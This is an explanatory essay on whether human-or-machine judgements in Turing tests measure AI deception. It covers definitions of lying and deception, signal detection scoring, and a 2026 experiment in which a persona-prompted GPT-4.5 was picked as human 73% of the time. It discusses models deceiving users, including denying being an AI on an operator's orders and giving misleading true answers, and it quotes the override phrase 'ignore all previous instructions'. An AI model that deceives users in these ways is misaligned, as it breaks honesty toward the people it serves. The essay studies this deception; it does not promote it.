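# Human-or-Machine Judgements as a Measure of AI Deception

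## What deception means here, and what the Turing test asks

In the Turing test, a person types questions and tries to tell a machine from a human. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed it in 1950 as a more workable substitute for the question of whether machines can think. Large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text to produce more of it, now do well on the test, and some researchers treat their success as a measure of how well they can deceive.

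In a three-party Turing test, an interrogator questions two witnesses at once, one a person and the other a language model, and then says which is the human. The experimenters give the model a persona prompt, which contains instructions to play a particular human character with a particular way of writing. In one round, a student chats with both witnesses for five minutes on a split screen, knowing that one is a model, and picks the model as the human. Researchers in San Diego published an experiment of this kind in 2026, in which interrogators picked GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, as the human 73% of the time, according to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*.

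Her wrong answer may reflect the model's skill at misleading, but it may equally reflect her ideas about how chatbots write, a human witness who gave flat answers, or the skill of whoever wrote the persona prompt. Even the researchers describe the result differently. Cameron Jones, who conducted the study, calls the test "a game about lying for the models" and adds that models seem to be really good at it. His co-author, Benjamin Bergen, says the test increasingly measures humanlikeness. Whether a high score for humanlikeness is also a high score for lying depends on how one defines lying and deception.

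### Lying, deceiving and misleading

Philosophers usually start from Arnold Isenberg's definition of a lie as a statement that the speaker does not believe, made so that someone else will believe it. In *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008), a survey of the debate, James Mahon splits this into four conditions: the speaker must make a statement, believe it is false, address it to another person, and intend that person to believe it. The statement need not be false. In a story by Sartre, a prisoner tries to mislead his captors by naming a cemetery as his comrade's hiding place, and the comrade happens to be there. On Isenberg's definition the prisoner lied, although he did not deceive his captors about where the man was.

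On the traditional definition, to deceive is to intentionally cause someone to hold a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. A person can do this without making a statement, for example by packing a bag, wearing a police uniform or keeping silent. Unlike lying, deceiving requires that someone actually be fooled. The Turing test measures only what the interrogator ends up believing. A model could therefore pass without saying anything false about itself if its spelling struck the interrogator as human, while a model that produced falsehoods in every line but fooled no one would score nothing.

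Philosophers disagree about whether deception must be intentional. Suppose Steffi tells Paul about a talk on "Lewis and the Christians", meaning the philosopher David Lewis, and Paul concludes that the talk is about C. S. Lewis. Some philosophers hold that she has deceived him inadvertently, but many others reserve "deceive" for intentional cases and would say only that she misled him. Philosophers also disagree about whether the deceiver must believe the claim is false. Thomas Carson's looser definition requires only that the deceiver does not believe it is true. Under this definition, someone who has no idea whether a bridge is safe, but deliberately convinces a walker that it is, deceives her if the bridge is dangerous. This definition suits language models better than the traditional one, since a model may produce a confident sentence without having anything that amounts to an opinion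 on whether it is true.

Deception requires an intention, and intentions are hard to locate in software. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), a review of research on persuasion and deception by language models, describes an unresolved argument about whether models have them. On some accounts, models have the right kind of causal and historical contact with the world to have beliefs and intentions, while on others they have merely learned patterns in the form of language.

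Some researchers therefore define deception by its effects rather than by mental states. According to Shkolnikov's *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), Park and colleagues (2024) count a system as deceptive if it systematically produces false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth, whether or not it has beliefs or goals of its own. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) also requires that the person who forms the false belief then act in a way that benefits the system. Such definitions are attractive because the victim of a fraud loses the same money whether or not the software intended anything. Shkolnikov illustrates their weakness with a thought experiment in which a machine tosses one coin to determine whether it trades on inside information and another to determine whether it admits to this. In a quarter of runs, it trades and denies it. A definition based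 only on outcomes counts those runs as deception, although the two tosses are independent and nothing in the machine selects the false report for its effect on anybody.

The functional approach keeps the concepts of belief and intention but attributes them to a system based on its behaviour or training. Jones and Bergen place Ward and colleagues' (2023) work on defining AI deception in this category. For belief, *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) offers a pragmatic rule from the philosopher Daniel Dennett: a system has a belief to the extent that assuming so helps predict what it does. For intention, Shkolnikov proposes comparing two falsehoods. A model that has made an insider trade can protect its gains by falsely denying it, but a model that has not made one gains nothing by falsely confessing. A model that favours only the false denial is responding to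 what the falsehood gains it, while one that favours both falsehoods is merely unreliable.

Such tests improve on counting false statements, but they are awkward to run on language models. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* points out that a change of context easily changes what a model appears to believe, and that models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. The field has also not settled on one approach. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) defines deception as a deliberate attempt to create or maintain a belief that the model considers false, which restores both conditions that *AI Deception* removes. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) reports that 39% of 18 papers on deceptive algorithms in games gave no formal definition of deception.

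### From influence to strategic deception

Jones and Bergen define a series of terms, each a special case of the one before. Influence means changing an agent's beliefs or behaviour in any way. Persuasion is influence that works through a person's thinking or decision-making and that the person could in principle resist, which excludes coercion. Persuasion is rational when it openly offers reasons and evidence, and it is manipulation when it covertly exploits weaknesses in how the person makes decisions. Deception is manipulation that works by creating a false belief. Strategic deception is deception that depends on incentives or instructions. The system can produce true output and does so when the situation rewards it, but it produces misleading output when the situation rewards that instead.

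Strategic deception serves much the same purpose as intent in the traditional definition, but makes no claim about an inner life. An experimenter can test for it by changing the instruction or the reward and checking whether the falsehoods appear or disappear. Hallucination, the confident invention of facts, should not respond to these changes in this way. Jones and Bergen list three ways a model may come to behave deceptively: from examples in its training text, from direct reward for misleading people during later training, and from instructions in the prompt that it has learned to follow. A persona prompt is an example of the third. A model that plays a human witness is therefore deceiving strategically almost by definition, provided it would describe itself truthfully without the prompt.

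Jones and Bergen admit two weaknesses in the taxonomy. The first is that it rests on falsity, which is often hard to establish because people dispute many claims, accepted truths change, and researchers bring their own biases. The Turing test largely avoids this problem, since the experimenter knows which witness is the machine. The second, more serious weakness is that "deception" without any requirement of intent is broader than the ordinary word. Jones and Bergen concede that one could arguably rename the non-strategic kind "misleading output" and set it aside. They keep the broad usage because experiments often leave the mechanism behind a false belief unclear, and because even unintended falsehoods can make people's sources of information less reliable.

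Those are good reasons, and the broad sense of deception (influencing someone by bringing them to hold a false belief) is a workable default as long as anyone who means more than that says so. But in this sense, a model that wins a round of the Turing test has deceived its interrogator by definition. The win doesn't show whether the model intended to deceive, or how well it would convince someone of a falsehood on any other subject.

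### Four cases

The definitions come apart on quite ordinary examples.

| Case | Traditional: intent and disbelief | Effect-based: a false belief | Strategic: depends on instructions or incentives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hallucinated fact | No | Yes, if the user believes it | No |
| A role that the user asked for | No | No, unless the user falls for it | No |
| Denying being an AI on an operator's orders | Disputed; the operator has the intent | Yes, if the user believes it | Yes, if the model would otherwise tell the truth |
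| A true but misleading answer | Yes, if the speaker means to mislead | Yes, if the user draws the false conclusion | Yes, if the wording shifts with the incentive |

Suppose a model invents a court ruling and a lawyer believes it is real. This counts as deception only under an effect-based definition, and not under every version of one. *AI Deception* also requires that the lawyer's mistake benefit the system, and it is hard to see how it would.

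*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) lists role play, jokes and fiction as settings in which a false sentence is not a lie. For example, a user might ask a model to be a sea captain, and the model might answer that it was born in Portsmouth. The user set up that fiction, but the case becomes harder if the user stops treating it as fiction. Someone who has talked to the same invented character for months may start to believe some of the false things it says, even though no one intended them to.

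The operator's case is closest to the Turing test. A company instructs its support model to claim to be a person, and a customer asks and believes the answer. The company intends that false belief. Shkolnikov compares the model to a person who reads out a misleading script. The listener may well be deceived, but the strategy came from the script. His definition of deceit nevertheless allows for an objective that someone else supplies, so the model may still be deceiving the customer even though the plan was not its own.

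Unlike this customer, an interrogator knows that one of the witnesses is a machine and has agreed to guess which. Some philosophers, including Jennifer Saul, count an untruth as a lie only if the speaker believes they are in a setting where speakers vouch for the truth of what they say. A witness in an agreed guessing game arguably vouches for nothing, much as a poker player does not vouch for a bluff. If so, Jones's "game about lying" may contain no lies, although it contains deception whenever the machine wins.

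True but misleading answers, which philosophers call palters, raise the opposite problem. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. She truthfully replies that he has been ill with mononucleosis for two weeks, but doesn't mention that she had a date with him the night before. A support model could do the same by answering "are you a real person?" with "our team is here around the clock". Checking only whether each sentence is true would miss this kind of deception. Starace and colleagues cite an experiment in which language models misled readers about legislation through phrasing alone, with no outright falsehood.

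### Turing's game

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, starts with a game played by three people. A man and a woman sit apart from an interrogator, who knows them only as X and Y and tries to work out which is which from their typewritten answers. The man tries to make the interrogator choose wrongly, so if asked about his hair, he may describe a woman's haircut. The woman tries to help the interrogator, and Turing thinks her best strategy is probably to tell the truth. Insisting that she is the woman doesn't help, because the man can say the same. Turing then replaces the man with a machine and asks whether the interrogator will be wrong as often as before. He expected that in about fifty years, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes of questioning.

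*Stuck in the Turing Matrix* (Collins, 2026) summarises the work of Susan Sterrett, who finds two tests in Turing's paper. She calls the version with the man and the woman the Original Imitation Game. In the Standard Turing Test, the version researchers now run, the interrogator chooses between a machine and a human. Turing's text supports both readings, since he later restates the game with a man in the woman's place.

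The choice between the original game and the standard test matters for measuring deception. The original game includes a human benchmark, because Turing compares the machine's success with that of a man who is also pretending to be what he is not. The standard test lacks this benchmark because the human witness only has to be himself. If a machine beats him, it has seemed more human than a truthful human did, but the result doesn't show how well a person would manage an equally demanding pretence.

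### Was fooling people the point?

Many critics have assumed that deception was the point of the Turing test. Collins quotes the philosopher Markus Pantsar, who finds it puzzling to tie intelligence to a form of deception, and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who reports that many AI researchers have long dismissed the test as a distraction because of its focus on fooling humans. Gonçalves (2025), in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, replies that this complaint applies to a later reinterpretation of the test, not to Turing's own view. On his account, Turing wanted to know whether a machine could learn to command language, which his opponents regarded as the hallmark of thinking, and deception was only a playful means to that end. Turing had been content with chess as a testbed until Geoffrey Jefferson and Michael Polanyi raised their objections in 1949. In a 1951 lecture,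 he warned against arranging a machine's education so that it simply took on a form intended in advance, which he called a gross form of cheating, almost on a par with hiding a man inside the machine. Gonçalves concludes that a machine engineered specifically to pass the test does not qualify for it.

The 1950 paper fits that conclusion less well than Gonçalves suggests. Turing considers the objection that an interrogator could expose the machine by its perfect arithmetic, and answers that the machine, "programmed for playing the game", would deliberately introduce mistakes calculated to confuse. In his sample questions, a witness takes about thirty seconds to add 34,957 and 70,764 and answers 105,621 instead of 105,721, though Turing does not remark on the error. Gonçalves relies on another passage, in which human fallibility arises naturally from learning, but he has to insert words in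 square brackets to make the sentence read that way. He argues convincingly that Turing wanted the game to provide evidence about thinking, but less convincingly about the means, because Turing expected a successful machine to mislead on purpose. Even if Gonçalves is wrong about the means, Turing offers a win as evidence of intelligence, never as a measure of how well a machine deceives.

The reinterpretation Gonçalves has in mind began with Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist who published "How to Make a Computer Appear Intelligent" in 1962. By 1966 he had built ELIZA, a chatbot that learned nothing and worked from pre-scripted psychological prompts. He wanted to find out how simple a program could be and still have people credit it with intelligence. People's readiness to do so is now known as the ELIZA effect. Weizenbaum described his experiment as a striking form of Turing's test.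 From the early 1990s, the annual Loebner Prize competition rewarded chatbots in the same tradition, and a program called PC Therapist won the first three rounds.

Turing had noticed the effect himself. In a 1948 report he wrote that playing chess against a machine feels like pitting one's wits against something alive, and that whether we see intelligence in a thing depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the thing. A win in the Turing test therefore always depends partly on the interrogator. The San Diego researchers included ELIZA among their witnesses as a baseline, which gives some idea of how much the interrogator contributes. The ELIZA effect differs somewhat from the student's error, because a person can credit a program with understanding while knowing that it is a program.

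### Capability and propensity

A model's capability is what it can do when given a task, while its propensity is what it tends to do unasked. A test with a persona prompt gives evidence only about capability, because the experimenters supply the aim and much of the method. In the San Diego experiment, the same models did far worse without their personas, which shows how much the method contributes. Someone planning a deception would need both to appear human-like and to work out what that takes, and Bergen commented that models can do the former but are perhaps less able to do the latter.

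Shkolnikov draws a related distinction between deceptive capability and deceptive selection. If a swindler uses a model to write a fraudulent letter, the model shows the capability, but it need not have selected misleading words for their effect on the reader. Selection concerns why a model produced an output, while propensity concerns how often it produces such outputs without being asked. A model that hallucinates constantly has a high propensity to mislead in the broad sense, but it may not select any output for its misleading effect. A model that passes for human whenever someone tells it to may always admit to being an AI when it has no such instruction.

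## How verdicts are turned into a score

In a three-party test, the interrogator must pick either the person or the machine as the human. The machine's win rate is the share of games in which interrogators pick the machine, and interrogator accuracy is the share in which they pick the person, so the two add up to 100%. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, report that GPT-4.5 with its persona prompt won 185 of 254 games in the San Diego experiment, a win rate of 73%. Interrogators were right in the other 69 games, or 27%. Random guessing would have made them right in about 127.

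A two-party test has no such balance, because the interrogator meets one witness at a time and can call all of them human. Suppose judges call a machine human 80% of the time. If they also call real people human 80% of the time, they cannot tell the two apart, but if the rate for real people is 98%, they can do so fairly well, despite a tendency to answer "human". A machine's pass rate therefore means little without the rate for human witnesses.

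The human pass rate is usually well below 100%. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, found pass rates of 54% for GPT-4, 22% for ELIZA and 67% for people. They suggest that people are easy to identify while machines are poor, and that interrogators will more often mistake a person for a machine as they come to expect more of machines. In their earlier online experiment, *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), some human witnesses pretended to be an AI for fun, which lowers the human pass rate and makes it easier for a machine to match.

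Overall accuracy can also mislead. *Judging the Judges* (Rathi, Bergen and Jones, 2025) analysed 616 live two-party games, 395 of them (64%) with a machine as the witness. The interrogators were right 64% of the time, but an interrogator who answered "machine" every time would have done equally well.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory, a standard method in the psychology of perception, measures how well judges tell people from machines separately from any preference for one answer. It assumes that each witness gives the judge an impression of humanness, which varies in strength from witness to witness. On a graph, the impressions left by people form one bell curve and those left by machines another. Sensitivity, written d' and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, measured in standard deviations (the usual unit for a curve's spread).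 If the curves coincide, d' is zero and the judge is guessing.

The judge calls a witness human when the impression is stronger than some cut-off. The criterion, c, is the position of that cut-off relative to the midpoint between the two peaks. A negative c means the judge leans towards "human", and a positive c towards "machine".

Researchers calculate both quantities from two rates. A hit is a human witness whom the judge calls human, and a false alarm is a machine that the judge calls human. The hit rate is therefore the human pass rate, and the false-alarm rate is the machine's pass rate. The function z converts a rate into a position on the bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. For a yes/no task, the formulas are:

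d' = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −0.5 × [z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

In the games that Rathi and colleagues analysed, interrogators judged 71% of humans and 40% of machines to be human. Since z(71%) is 0.55 and z(40%) is −0.25, d' is about 0.81 and c is about −0.15. The interrogators had a modest ability to tell people from machines, and they leaned slightly towards answering "human". An interrogator who always answers "machine" has equal hit and false-alarm rates, and so has no sensitivity even if their accuracy looks high. The 40% is an average over ELIZA and nine prompts for the model GPT-4o, so the d' of 0.81 describes the machines as a group rather than any one of them.

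In the 2024 result, interrogators judged people to be human 67% of the time and GPT-4 54% of the time. The same formula gives a d' of about 0.34 for GPT-4, compared with about 1.21 for ELIZA. Interrogators therefore still had some ability to tell GPT-4 from a person, even though they called it human more often than not.

A forced choice between two witnesses needs a different formula. The judge now compares two impressions and picks the stronger. Both impressions vary, so the difference between them varies more than either does alone, by a factor of root 2 (about 1.41). This gives:

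d' = √2 × z(proportion correct)

Comparing two witnesses is easier than judging one. An unbiased judge with a d' of 0.81 would be right about 66% of the time with a single witness, but about 72% of the time with a person and a machine side by side. The forced-choice formula assumes that the judge does not favour one side of the screen. Researchers differ over whether to include the factor of root 2. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) asked people and models to choose between paired texts. They left the factor out, so their values are about 1.41 times as large as this formula would give.

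### When interrogators are reliably wrong

Interrogators were right 27% of the time against GPT-4.5 with a persona. Since z(27%) is about −0.61, d' is about −0.86. ELIZA won 31 of its 133 games in the same experiment, so interrogators were right 77% of the time against it, and d' is about +1.03.

If interrogators had been unable to tell GPT-4.5 from a person, its d' would have been close to zero. Instead, it was almost as far from zero as ELIZA's, but with the opposite sign. Interrogators separated GPT-4.5 from people nearly as well as they separated ELIZA from people, but they attached the labels the wrong way round. Reversing every verdict would have made them right 73% of the time. A win rate well above 50% is therefore evidence that interrogators noticed a difference and misread it, rather than evidence that the model was indistinguishable from a person.

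*The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) similarly argues from the logic of the game that a machine should never outperform people and that its best possible score is 50%. Jones and Bergen defend scores above 50%. They point out that if two real people competed as witnesses, one might well win more often because of their personality or way of writing. On this view, a machine can seem more human than most people, much as it might write better poems. They add that the human witnesses might have done as well as the machine if they too had played an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang.

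This defence explains how a machine can score 73%, but it doesn't make the machine indistinguishable from people, since a charming person who won 73% of games would also stand out. Whether that matters depends on what the score is meant to measure. If it is meant to measure false belief, a d' of −0.86 is a worse result for the interrogators than zero, because they ended most games, rather than half of them, believing something untrue.

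Negative d' values are unusual but not unique to GPT-4.5. When Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4 to judge which text in each pair was human-written, it tended to choose the machine's, and its d' was clearly below zero.

All the values given here for live tests pool many judges, which obscures the differences between them. In the San Diego experiment, each interrogator met GPT-4.5 with its persona only once, so an individual's d' can't be calculated from the results. A group in which every interrogator has a 27% chance of being right produces the same total as a group in which 27% of interrogators always spot the machine and the rest never do. Advice about who needs protecting from impersonation would be quite different for the two groups.

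Pooling can also shrink d' in a yes/no task. For example, two judges could each have a d' of 1. A generous one might call 93% of people and 69% of machines human, and a suspicious one only 31% of people and 7% of machines. Averaging their rates gives 62% and 38%, for a pooled d' of about 0.62.

### Why "no significant difference" is weak evidence

The usual statistical test assumes that interrogators are guessing (the null hypothesis) and checks whether the results are too lopsided to fit that assumption. The test works well for showing that people can spot a machine but badly for showing that they can't, because a result that fits guessing may also fit many other possibilities. Jones and Bergen note in their 2023 paper that anyone who claims to have found nothing can be told they did not look hard enough.

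With a persona prompt, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B won 49 of 108 games (45%) against undergraduates in the San Diego experiment. That is not significantly below 50%, and Jones and Bergen count it as a pass. But the 95% confidence interval, the range of underlying win rates reasonably compatible with the result, runs from about 36% to 55%, so the students may have been guessing or may have been able to pick out the person nearly two-thirds of the time.

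This rule also makes a small experiment easier to pass than a large one. If a researcher ran only ten games and interrogators caught the machine in eight of them, the result would still not differ significantly from guessing. The same effect appears in real data for GPT-4.5 without a persona. It won 32 of 76 games (42%) against participants from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies, which is not significantly below chance. With the undergraduates' games included, it won 50 of 141 (35%), and the interval of roughly 28% to 44% excludes 50%. The undergraduates were better at the task, which accounts for some of the drop, but the Prolific games alone were too few to rule out a sizeable disadvantage.

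An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the person claiming no difference. The researcher first chooses the largest difference that would be too small to matter, say ten percentage points either side of 50%. The machine then passes if the 90% confidence interval for its win rate lies entirely between 40% and 60%. LLaMa's result against the undergraduates fails, because its 90% interval runs from about 38% to 53%. A machine whose true win rate was exactly 50% would need about 215 games for an 80% chance of passing, or about 860 games if the margin were five points.

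The choice of comparison matters as much as the number of games. In the 2023 experiment, interrogators called GPT-4 human in 49.7% of 855 two-party games when it used the best prompt, nicknamed Dragon. If the games are independent, that is enough to establish equivalence to 50% within five percentage points. But interrogators in the same experiment called real people human 66% of the time, so the result establishes equivalence to chance but not to human performance.

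Jones and Bergen address the null-result problem by including a weak chatbot. If interrogators were bored or clicking at random, they would fail to spot ELIZA as well. In the 2024 experiment, they committed in advance to counting GPT-4 as having passed only if ELIZA's pass rate was significantly below 50% and GPT-4's was not. ELIZA's credible interval (a similar range, from a different branch of statistics) ran from 15% to 31%, and GPT-4's from 44% to 63%. Interrogators who called GPT-4 human reported an average confidence of 73%, which makes random clicking less likely.

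Psychologists call this kind of comparison with a weak chatbot a manipulation check. It rules out the possibility that nobody was paying attention, but it doesn't show that the experiment could have detected a subtler difference. ELIZA's win rate in the three-party test was 27 points below chance, and a study that can detect a gap of that size may still miss one of five or ten points. A convincing claim of parity therefore needs an equivalence test as well as a weak chatbot.

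ELIZA is also an odd choice for a floor. In the 2023 experiment, it passed more often than every version of GPT-3.5 tested, partly because some interrogators thought it was "too bad" to be a current AI. In the three-party test, some picked it as the human because they didn't expect an AI to be so rude. These interrogators were paying attention but had the wrong idea of what a machine sounds like, so not every vote for ELIZA is a sign of carelessness.

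### What counts as passing

Turing never set a pass mark. He introduced his 70% forecast as one of his "own beliefs", next to a prediction about how people would use the word "thinking" by the end of the century. Later writers turned the forecast into a rule that a machine passes if it fools at least 30% of interrogators. The best-known program declared to have passed under this rule is Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy at an event marking the sixtieth anniversary of Turing's death. Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, argue that those who announced its success mistook a prediction for a scoring criterion.

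The 30% rule is also lenient. Interrogators who are right 70% of the time in a three-party test have a d' of about 0.74, so they can still tell the machine from the person fairly often. In a two-party test, a 30% pass rate doesn't correspond to a fixed level of sensitivity, because sensitivity also depends on how often the same judges call people human.

A threshold of 50% has a clearer rationale, because at that point interrogators do no better than chance. In a three-party test, it also means the machine does as well as the human witnesses, because the human wins every game that the machine loses. But a machine can also reach 50% because the interrogator knows too little to judge. Jones and Bergen give the example of a witness who says nothing, which leaves the interrogator to guess.

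In a two-party test, a machine can reach the 50% expected by chance and still be judged human less often than people are. In 2024, GPT-4 was judged human 54% of the time, which met the 50% threshold, and Jones and Bergen declared a pass. But people were judged human significantly more often, at 67%. Jones and Bergen have argued that it may be unfair to hold machines to the human rate, since a machine must deceive while a person need only be honest. That objection is reasonable if the aim is to grade the machine's intelligence, but if the aim is to find out whether people can tell the difference, the human rate is the right comparison, even if the tasks are unequal.

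The same results can pass or fail depending on the threshold:

| Threshold | GPT-4, two-party (54%; people 67%) | GPT-4.5 with persona, three-party (73%) | ELIZA, three-party (23%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fools at least 30% of interrogators | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Interrogators do no better than chance | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Seems human at least as often as people do | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Indistinguishable from people in either direction | Fail | Fail | Fail |

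None of these rows uses Turing's own benchmark, the man imitating a woman. Temtsin and colleagues are unusual in that they ran that game as well as the one with a machine. By Turing's benchmark, GPT-4-Turbo failed badly, because interrogators correctly identified the person and the machine in 36 of 37 games, compared with 16 of 37 for the man and the woman.

The man-woman game takes considerable effort to run, and 37 games give only a rough estimate of the benchmark. Accuracy was 43%, with a confidence interval from 28% to 59%, so Turing's benchmark may be no different from chance. Temtsin and colleagues concede that their statistics alone give no reason to prefer that benchmark to chance, but they recommend the man-woman game because it is closer to what Turing proposed. The game also addresses the complaint about fairness, since the man has to deceive too.

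## Live conversations: can people pick out the machine?

Before 2025, the results of live tests varied widely with the format. The largest test was Human or Not, an online game from 2023 in which players chatted with an anonymous partner for two minutes and then said whether it was a person or a bot. More than 1.5 million people took part, according to *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues, 2026). They were right 68% of the time overall, but only 60% of the time when their partner was a bot. The designers gave the bots backstories, slang and deliberate mistakes, and made some of them leave mid-game. Short messages and strict turn-taking also gave players little chance to probe.

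In two-party tests, models with a persona prompt did better than that. Jones and Bergen cite pass rates of 54% for GPT-4 and 77% for GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model. But in three-party tests of older models, Restrepo Echavarría found that interrogators identified the machine more than 90% of the time, as did Temtsin and colleagues.

A three-party test should be harder for the machine, since the interrogator can compare it with a real person and can't call both witnesses human. But the early studies also used different models and prompts, so they don't show how much of the gap came from the format.

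### The San Diego experiment

Jones and Bergen tested newer models in the harder format. They first recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at UC San Diego, with an average age of 21, and then repeated the study with 158 Prolific workers, with an average age of 39. Each participant signed up for eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human witness. Messages could be up to 300 characters long, and interrogators gave a confidence rating and a reason with each verdict. Interrogators did not find out between rounds whether their verdicts were right.

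The analysis covers 1,023 games. The median conversation had eight messages, so a typical interrogator saw only about four replies from each witness.

A language model can write a reply far faster than a person can type one, which would give it away. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), the preprint of the study, describes the delay added to each of the models' replies. The delay was one second, plus about 0.3 seconds per character of the reply, about 0.03 seconds per character of the message it answered, and a random pause for thought. A 40-character answer to a 40-character question took about 14 seconds, not counting the random pause. The screen also showed a typing animation for both witnesses after a few seconds, whether or not the person had started to type. These measures made speed a poor clue, so the result applies to a model combined with software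 that hides how fast it is.

The experimenters tested GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1-405B with two prompts. Even the shorter prompt told the models that they were in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that they were human. It also gave them the rules, a description of the screen, recent news and facts that participants would know, such as the psychology courses on offer or the pay for the Prolific study. The persona prompt added the character of a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The models had the same goal and background information in both conditions, so the difference between the conditions was the character.

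The win rates were as follows, with the number of games won in brackets:

| Witness | Undergraduates | Prolific workers | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69.2% (74 of 107) | 75.5% (111 of 147) | 72.8% (185 of 254) |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45.4% (49 of 108) | 64.7% (90 of 139) | 56.3% (139 of 247) |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26.4% (14 of 53) | 47.1% (33 of 70) | 38.2% (47 of 123) |
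| GPT-4.5 without persona | 27.7% (18 of 65) | 42.1% (32 of 76) | 35.5% (50 of 141) |
| ELIZA | 18.3% (11 of 60) | 27.4% (20 of 73) | 23.3% (31 of 133) |
| GPT-4o without persona | 16.7% (9 of 54) | 25.4% (18 of 71) | 21.6% (27 of 125) |

### How much the persona mattered

The persona raised GPT-4.5's win rate by 37 percentage points and LLaMa's by 18. The software assigned witnesses at random, so the likely cause is the prompt rather than differences between the interrogators who met each version. Most interrogators met the persona twice, played once by each model, so they might have recognised it the second time. Jones and Bergen checked for this and found no significant improvement at the second meeting.

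Without the persona, GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group, even though it was told to seem human. But the comparison involves fairly few games, and when the two groups are combined, GPT-4.5 leads ELIZA by 12 points, which would be significant on a simple test (p ≈ 0.03). GPT-4.5 probably had some advantage over ELIZA without the persona, but a small one compared with what the persona added.

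Quoting a model's score without its prompt can be misleading, as GPT-4o's results show. GPT-4o passed 77% of the time in the two-party test but won only 22% of its three-party games. It had no persona in the three-party games, and the San Diego experiment did not include a version with one, so the results cannot show how much of the drop came from the missing persona and how much from the presence of a human rival.

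Jones and Bergen chose the persona because it had worked best in a pilot. Visitors to their public website played against seven models with five prompts, and the winning combinations went into the main experiment. The main experiment used new participants, so lucky results in the pilot don't inflate its win rates. But the 73% describes one of the best combinations the researchers could find, and a typical prompt might do much worse. The experiment also doesn't show which part of the character helped, because the youth, shyness and slang were tested together.

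### Why the students did better

The undergraduates were better at spotting each of the six machines than the Prolific workers were, by 6 to 21 points. This may be because they had more in common with the human witness. A student can ask a fellow student about lunch spots on campus or the latest slang, while two Prolific workers may have little in common beyond using the website. The models had information about the course schedule, but would have had more trouble answering questions about lunch spots.

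The undergraduates also set more logic and maths problems, while the Prolific workers more often asked about emotions or tried to get the witness to say something taboo. But this difference does not seem to explain the gap in accuracy, because the undergraduates were more accurate with all but one of the strategies that Jones and Bergen compared.

Within each group, age, knowledge of language models and frequency of chatbot use made no significant difference to accuracy. Workers recruited through Prolific improved slightly as they played more games, even without feedback, but the undergraduates did not.

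### What interrogators asked

Jones and Bergen used GPT-4o to sort the conversations by the interrogator's strategy. Earlier studies had found that its classifications matched those of human raters about as well as the raters' matched each other. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games, asking what the witness had been doing or what job they had. In half of the games they asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. In 19% they asked outright whether the witness was human, and in 13% they tested the witness's awareness of things like the weather or the game's interface. Only 12% of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning, which would include Turing's sums and chess problems.

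Interrogators were right most often when they used less popular tactics, either typing something strange, such as nonsense words, or trying a "jailbreak", a message meant to override the model's instructions (for example, "ignore all previous instructions"). They were least accurate when they asked about the weather or human experience. Jones and Bergen suggest that models handle questions about human experience easily because their training text contains so many descriptions of being in love or feeling the wind on one's face.

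This evidence is too weak to justify teaching people to type nonsense to strangers. Few interrogators tried it, and those who did may have been more skilful in other ways. The accuracy figures also combine games against all six machines, so a strategy could appear successful because it exposes ELIZA, even if it helps little against GPT-4.5 with a persona. An experiment that assigned strategies at random would show whether the strategy itself improves accuracy, and against which machines. Jones and Bergen propose studying whether people can learn the more successful strategies.

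When interrogators explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned linguistic style (27%), such as a typo or informal wording, followed by the flow of the conversation (23%). Many could only report a gut feeling. The explanations associated with accurate verdicts were about how directly a witness handled questions and what the witness didn't know. Some interrogators correctly identified the human because that person "didn't know something that any AI should know". To pass as human, a model therefore has to hide much of what it knows.

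Style is also what the persona prompt controls most directly. Interrogators who look for slang and casual typing are looking for features the experimenters told the model to produce.

### Confident and wrong

Interrogators who felt more confident were more likely to be right against ELIZA and GPT-4o, but less likely to be right against GPT-4.5 with a persona. One interrogator was 87% confident that GPT-4.5 was the person, explaining that it had "human vibes" while the other witness, who was the human, had "human imitation vibes".

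People therefore could not rely on how certain they felt to tell when they had been fooled. They were not much better at judging their overall performance. The undergraduates' estimates of how many games they had got right were somewhat related to their actual scores, but the Prolific workers' estimates were not.

Some of the most confident mistakes were judgements that ELIZA was human. One interrogator was 100% sure that it was a "typical confused person" who didn't know what to talk about. Another, much less sure, judged it human because it was not helping, which they thought an AI wouldn't know how to do. A third was 87% confident that ELIZA was the human because the other witness, a real person, seemed too hostile to be human.

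ELIZA did not match these interrogators' idea of AI as a polite, helpful assistant. Neither does a terse, slangy persona, but GPT-4.5 won three times as often as ELIZA, so it must also have done something ELIZA could not.

### Fifteen minutes instead of five

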